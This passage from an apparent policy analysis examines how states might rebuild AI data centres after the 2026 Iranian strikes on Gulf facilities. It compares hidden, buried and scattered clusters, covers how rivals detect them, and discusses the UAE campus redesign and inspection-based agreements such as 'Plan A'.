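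Investors were much less worried about Amazon as a whole. Its shares fell sharply on the first Monday of the war and recovered within days, according to Halverson in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*. The company still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A few weeks before it gave up on recovering the lost data, it announced another $6 billion campus in Louisiana, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

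The earlier calculation found that frightened investors could delay a country's AI development as much as a long bombing campaign could. Events in the Gulf only partly support this, because one developer's pause doesn't show how far construction fell across the region. They do suggest that money for data centres can become scarce near the fighting while remaining plentiful elsewhere.

Gulf governments still have their own money and remain committed to AI. The UAE has revised the design of its planned AI campus in response to the attacks. But government money may not persuade foreign operators to return if they doubt that the host country can protect their sites. CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer for American technology companies if ordinary policies don't cover acts of war. That would protect the companies' finances, but the host country would still lose computing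 capacity after each strike.

### A company can leave

When AWS moved a Bahraini customer's systems to Europe, the customer could operate again and AWS kept the account, but Bahrain lost the computing capacity. A data centre in Europe cannot replace that capacity if Bahrain wants computing on its own soil, whether for security or because its laws require certain data to stay in the country.

A company therefore has less reason than a state to rebuild in a dangerous place. Suppose a $10 billion site earns $1 billion a month, as in the earlier model, but the company can keep $900 million of that by serving the same customers from spare capacity abroad. A local rebuild then adds only $100 million a month, so the site would have to survive 100 months to repay its cost. It would have to survive only ten months for a state that gets no benefit from capacity abroad.

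AWS has different plans for the two countries. In the UAE it is working to replace the damaged infrastructure and has promised an update "in the coming months". For Bahrain it has said only that it is committed to customers there "in the long term" and will give an update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS hasn't explained the difference. The most likely reasons are that it may still recover two of its three UAE zones, and that Iran attacked Bahrain again in July.

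AI training is easier to move abroad than a bank's records, because it doesn't have to run near customers and the law is less likely to tie it to one country. A foreign company whose Gulf cluster burned down might never return. An American developer that lost a site in Texas would probably move the work to its other American sites, so the United States would keep much of the kind of capacity that Bahrain lost.

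## Moving the rebuilt cluster to hidden, buried or scattered sites

If a state wants computing capacity on its own soil but the old site is too exposed, it can hide the new cluster, bury it, or scatter it across the country. The UAE is reportedly planning to scatter a very large AI project and may bury parts of it.

### What gives a cluster away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite pictures by its combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

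The search usually begins with documents. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American owners normally need a permit for them, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. News reports also help. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers scanned images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

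Cooling equipment also reveals a site's size. At a Google data centre in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

A government could slow a rival's search for the new site by keeping permits and announcements secret. It would still have to clear land and put up buildings, which show up even in the free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. A rival could also buy satellite analysis. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks data centres by satellite and sells the results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

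Some data center designs are harder to spot. A standard AWS building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Most of the computing capacity missing from Epoch's database is probably in sites it hasn't yet covered rather than in secret ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A struck state ordering replacements would have to hide a very large purchase from a rival that was looking for it. Data centres also need many other specialised parts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site. Anyone who helps build or run the site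 could also reveal it.

Uranium enrichment is far easier to hide than a large AI cluster. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, according to the World Nuclear Association. Doing that work over a year would take an average of 29 kilowatts, less than a third of what one current Nvidia rack draws. Older centrifuges use several times more, but still far less than a large AI cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the power draw of a cluster of 100,000 H100s as about 130 megawatts, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives it as about 150. Either figure is roughly 5,000 times what the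 modern enrichment plant needs.

The owner could keep this demand off the public grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible. The cluster would still give off the same amount of heat.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The table is based mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates.

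| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Very unlikely from images |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Hard |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | Mostly, if the owner isn't hiding it |
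| 100,000 | 130–150 MW | The same equipment on a much larger scale | Probably, even if the owner is hiding it |

The threshold of 10 megawatts comes from a single study. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, and that the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain. They think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

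An owner might disguise the site as another business that uses a lot of electricity day and night, such as a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

Chip records give a looser limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million. In either case, one secret owner is unlikely to hold all the untraced chips.

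A hidden cluster would therefore be a poor replacement for the largest visible ones. Even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about a fifteenth of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2. The gap may narrow as chips improve, because power use and cooling reveal a site, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. But rivals can use the newer chips in their visible clusters too.

These estimates don't cover how long a site could stay hidden, but nuclear programmes offer a rough guide. Iraq's enrichment work escaped discovery for most of a decade. Iran's plant at Fordow had been under construction for about three years when the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, and their intelligence agencies had known about it for some time. Both programmes used much less power than a large cluster, but a cluster needs secrecy for less time. If building the cluster takes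 two years and training a model takes nine months, the owner has to keep the site secret for less than three years before it can copy the weights elsewhere.

Secrecy is also expensive. The owner can't openly sell computing to customers, hire freely or borrow from ordinary lenders, and it has to give up efficient cooling if that would be too visible. If a rival finds the site, concealment won't protect it from a missile.

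A cluster hidden in the sea could use the water for cooling. Microsoft sank 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. It dropped the project in 2024, and a partly submerged site that opened near Shanghai in May 2026 was running at only 2.3 megawatts. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater but would struggle to repair them. They also expect the shipyards and cable-laying vessels to attract attention during construction, and think a state would more likely choose a site underground or one disguised as ordinary industry.

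### Putting the halls underground

Burying a cluster protects its most valuable parts, the servers and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a site above ground costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. If the halls are deep enough, a strike on the surface equipment stops the cluster but leaves the $26 billion of hardware intact. The owner has to replace transformers and chillers, which it can stockpile more cheaply than accelerators. Earlier calculations showed that the owner's best defence against repeated attacks was to limit the damage from each strike, and burial can do that even if it doesn't keep the cluster running.

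Keeping a buried cluster running is much harder, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat that must be removed. To remove one gigawatt with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius, pumps have to move about 24 cubic metres a second. Even an underground reservoir of a million cubic metres, warmed by 30 degrees, would absorb only about a day and a half of that heat. The site therefore needs chillers on the surface, or large pipes to a river or the sea.

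Power lines and data cables also have to enter the site somewhere, and an attacker can cut them there. On-site generators help only partly, since gas turbines need air and fuel and release hot exhaust.

The entrances have to stay usable too. Teague and colleagues report that Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can handle many of these interruptions, but technicians still have to reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and replace parts. Iran could fill the tunnels at Isfahan with soil because it was storing material there, but technicians and spare parts have to keep reaching a working cluster.

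The main published estimate of cost and construction time is still from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who say an underground data centre would cost several hundred billion dollars and take three to five times as long to build as a normal one. Their cost estimate may be too high. If they had a one-gigawatt site in mind and it cost $300 billion, everything except the computing hardware would cost $274 billion, about 23 times Epoch AI's figure for the same costs at a site above ground. Digging alone doesn't seem to explain such a large difference. The first phase of Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns, which store oil products about 130 metres underground, cost roughly S$950 million and provided 1.47 million cubic metres of storage. That price doesn't include the power and cooling a data centre needs, or protection against bombs, but it suggests that an underground site could cost tens of billions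 of dollars rather than hundreds.

Their estimate of construction time looks sounder. Like Pickaxe Mountain, the Singapore caverns were slow to build, taking about seven years to open.

Using an existing mine is quicker than digging a new site. The Lefdal data centre in Norway opened in a former mine in 2017 after about two years of work, and is cooled by cold water from the fjord beside it. Its owners advertised room for about 200 megawatts, so even this unusually good site could hold only part of a gigawatt cluster. Old mines also appear on maps, and few have a large power supply nearby. A state that wanted to use one after an attack would be better off finding it and connecting it to the grid beforehand.

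### The missile plant near Masyaf

Burial also changes how a rival might attack. The Israeli military says Iran began planning an underground missile factory near Masyaf in western Syria in late 2017, after an Israeli air strike on an above-ground rocket-engine plant. Workers dug the halls into a mountain, 70 to 130 metres below the surface. By 2021 they had finished the main excavation and started bringing in machinery.

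On the night of 8 September 2024, about 120 Israeli commandos landed there by helicopter. While aircraft struck targets in the area, the soldiers entered the tunnels, placed explosives on the production equipment, and left within three hours. Syrian authorities reported more than a dozen deaths. Israel publicly described the raid the following January and said the factory had been close to full operation, with a planned output of 100 to 300 missiles a year.

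Most of these details come from the attacker, which had reason to exaggerate how close the plant was to production. Even so, the raid shows that burial doesn't end the threat, because soldiers got in through the door of a factory whose rock could keep out bombs. Iran had spent nearly seven years on the factory, which by Israel's account had made only a few test missiles. Israel knew where it was and waited until the machinery was in place. An attacker might likewise wait until a cluster's accelerators were installed.

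But burial did make the attack harder. Israel had to risk 120 soldiers inside Syria instead of sending a few aircraft, and it could take that risk partly because Syria's government was weak and its air defences were poor. A similar raid inside the United States or China is hard to imagine. Those countries would have more to fear from sabotage by insiders or missiles aimed at the surface equipment. A smaller state with a hostile neighbour would have to guard its tunnels carefully against ground raids.

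### Spreading the cluster out

Suppose a state divides five gigawatts among 25 sites of 200 megawatts each, and an attacker can disable five sites before it runs short of missiles or comes under pressure to stop. The state would lose a fifth of its capacity, but it would lose all of it if it had built five one-gigawatt sites instead.

Each extra site needs its own substation, cooling, backup power and guards. An air-defence battery that could have protected a single campus covers only one of the 25 sites, and the attacker can choose the weakest. Scattering also conceals little, because each site would still draw 200 megawatts, far above the level at which a site becomes easy to find. To stay under 10 megawatts per site, the state would need 500 sites.

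All 25 sites may still depend on the same power stations and data cables. If a grid failure could stop them all, the owner has paid for separate sites whose chances of survival are not independent.

The distance between sites matters little for separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions or running small experiments. It matters more for training one large model, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every training step, the sites exchange an adjustment for each weight, average the adjustments and update their copies.

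Two sites training a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, have to send each other two terabytes at every step. This takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second. If the chips compute for 10 seconds per step and then wait for the data, they work only 38% of the time. If the sites instead exchange updates every 100 steps, the chips compute for 1,000 seconds and wait for 16, so they work 98% of the time. With the same 100-step interval, a much cheaper link of 10 gigabits per second raises the wait to 1,600 seconds, and the chips again work only 38% of the time.

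However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing, even if the chips stay busy.

Prime Intellect, an American company, tested this approach in late 2024 by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The machines exchanged updates every 100 steps and used 8 bits instead of 32 for each number sent, which cut the traffic about 400-fold. According to the company's technical report, the chips spent 96% of the time computing when all were in the United States, and 83% when they were spread around the world. The US result is encouraging for an owner whose sites are all in one country. But INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than leading models, and results from 112 chips may not hold for hundreds of thousands.

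China opened a network in December 2025 that links computing centres in 40 cities and, it claims, achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl, which sells data-centre services, repeats the figure without an independent test, and "efficiency" could mean several things. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a scattered cluster can train a leading model as well as a single site can.

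Scattering protects a training run only if the software can continue after losing a site. If every site has to finish each step before any can go on, a drone that disables one site could halt all 25. Designing the run to continue without a lost site would prevent that but slow training somewhat.

### The UAE changes its plans

The UAE-US AI Campus, which the two countries announced in 2025, was supposed to concentrate five gigawatts of computing on a 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion.

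Emirati officials began reviewing the country's AI data centre plan soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states. On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported that the planned campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Four of its six anonymous sources described this change. The six included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)).

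The government was also considering building some of the centres underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and north-east. The redesign includes equipment to intercept and jam drones and missiles. It is also likely to include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

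G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned". It said the project's details were under continuous review to meet the security and resilience standards expected of critical infrastructure, but didn't confirm or deny the new layout. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE. Reuters couldn't determine how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and deadlines.

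The first gigawatt will stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack, so the most advanced part of the project will remain in a place Iran already knows. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that they claimed showed the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

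Moving the first phase would also have wasted a lot of work. Within about a year of the announcement, the builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls and begun installing equipment. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished by October. Greg Jasmin of Khazna, the company building the campus, said in August that work had continued through the fighting because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already in storage there (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). Stockpiling on site protects the schedule from shipping delays, but it means one strike could destroy both the buildings and the stored equipment.

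Electricity will limit where the UAE can put the remaining four gigawatts. At full capacity, the project could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The mountains may be safer from missiles, but the government would have to bring in the power and find a way to release the heat. Underground construction crews may also be in demand elsewhere, because the UAE is considering moving parts of Dubai's new airport underground, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026).

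In October, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated Iran's threats, warning that cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region would be destroyed if war resumed. He said Iran had not yet put them on its target list (Fakti.bg's *Iran threatens to strike US technology infrastructure*), which is hard to reconcile with the April video and the attacks on AWS. On 30 November, i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reported that he had specifically threatened AI facilities still under construction. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reports that he told CNN such attacks would hurt every American family's savings.

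Iran's threats seem meant to frighten the United States and its investors out of resuming the war, so Iran has an interest in hitting sites that Americans have heard of. Scattering the cluster might help, because none of 20 modest data centres would be as famous as Stargate UAE. But if Iran does attack building sites, scattering will give it more to choose from.

### How secrecy can make a rival more dangerous

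A hidden site may escape attack, but the rival can't tell how much it has missed. As in the models of preventive war discussed earlier, a state that fears it would fail to detect secret work has a reason to strike without conclusive evidence.

A search that finds nothing may not end suspicion of a hidden site. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge Chinese military complex might conceal a data centre for developing AGI. He acknowledges that he has found no public evidence of one, but this does little to reassure him because China would hide the evidence if it were committed to such a programme. An intelligence agency that reasoned this way would be very hard to reassure through remote surveillance.

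Searching for hidden sites also produces false alarms. Suppose 1,000 sites in a country use enough power to be a cluster, but only one is. A rival's search method detects a real cluster 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It will flag about 50 sites that aren't clusters, so each flagged site has less than a 2% chance of being the real one. Better intelligence would shorten the list, but Scher and Thiergart warn that some methods of detecting underground construction can't distinguish a data centre from other works. A frightened attacker might strike several suspected sites to be reasonably sure of hitting the cluster, and some could be mines, shelters or military command posts. Hitting a command post could be far more dangerous than destroying the cluster, especially if the post controlled nuclear weapons.

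Burial and scattering don't require secrecy. An owner can publish a buried site's location and let inspectors in, as Iran did at Fordow for years after the site was exposed. A rival might still take the burial as a sign that the owner expected to do something worth attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings against fortification, which would avoid this suspicion, but a state that has just lost a cluster would find it hard to accept that its next one should be easy to destroy.

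### Rebuilding in the open under inspection

The alternative is to show the rival what the new cluster does. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would let each country regulate its own companies while the other checked the results. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $38 billion site, that is $38 million to $380 million, far less than burial would cost even on optimistic assumptions.

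Inspectors could watch the racks through tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still had doubts, the owner could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a regime technically sufficient for the sites it covers, but some of the tools are unfinished. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

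Defenders of Plan A answer that a covert project with few chips would fall far behind the open ones. This is plausible if computing power drives progress, but less so if the covert project can copy the open projects' software and ideas. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team disagreed about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them.

Inspection poses more immediate problems for a state that has just lost a cluster, because inspectors might help an attacker choose targets, as Saddam Hussein feared, or steal trade secrets or model weights. The state could choose inspectors from neutral countries and restrict what their instruments record, but it would have to trust those limits within months of being attacked.

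The owner could also expel the inspectors. A country that did this at a uranium plant would still need time to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but a cluster can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run in hours. A rival would have little warning, so it might insist on a way to shut the cluster down remotely. The owner would be reluctant to give that power to a country that had just bombed it.

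Inspection also protects a cluster only from an attacker that objects to what the cluster is for. It failed to protect Osirak because Israel didn't trust the inspectors to stop a weapons programme. Iran's threats against the UAE's campus have little to do with which models OpenAI trains there. Its main reasons for attacking the site are the American owners and the cost to their investors, and these would remain even if inspectors proved that the site served only civilian customers.
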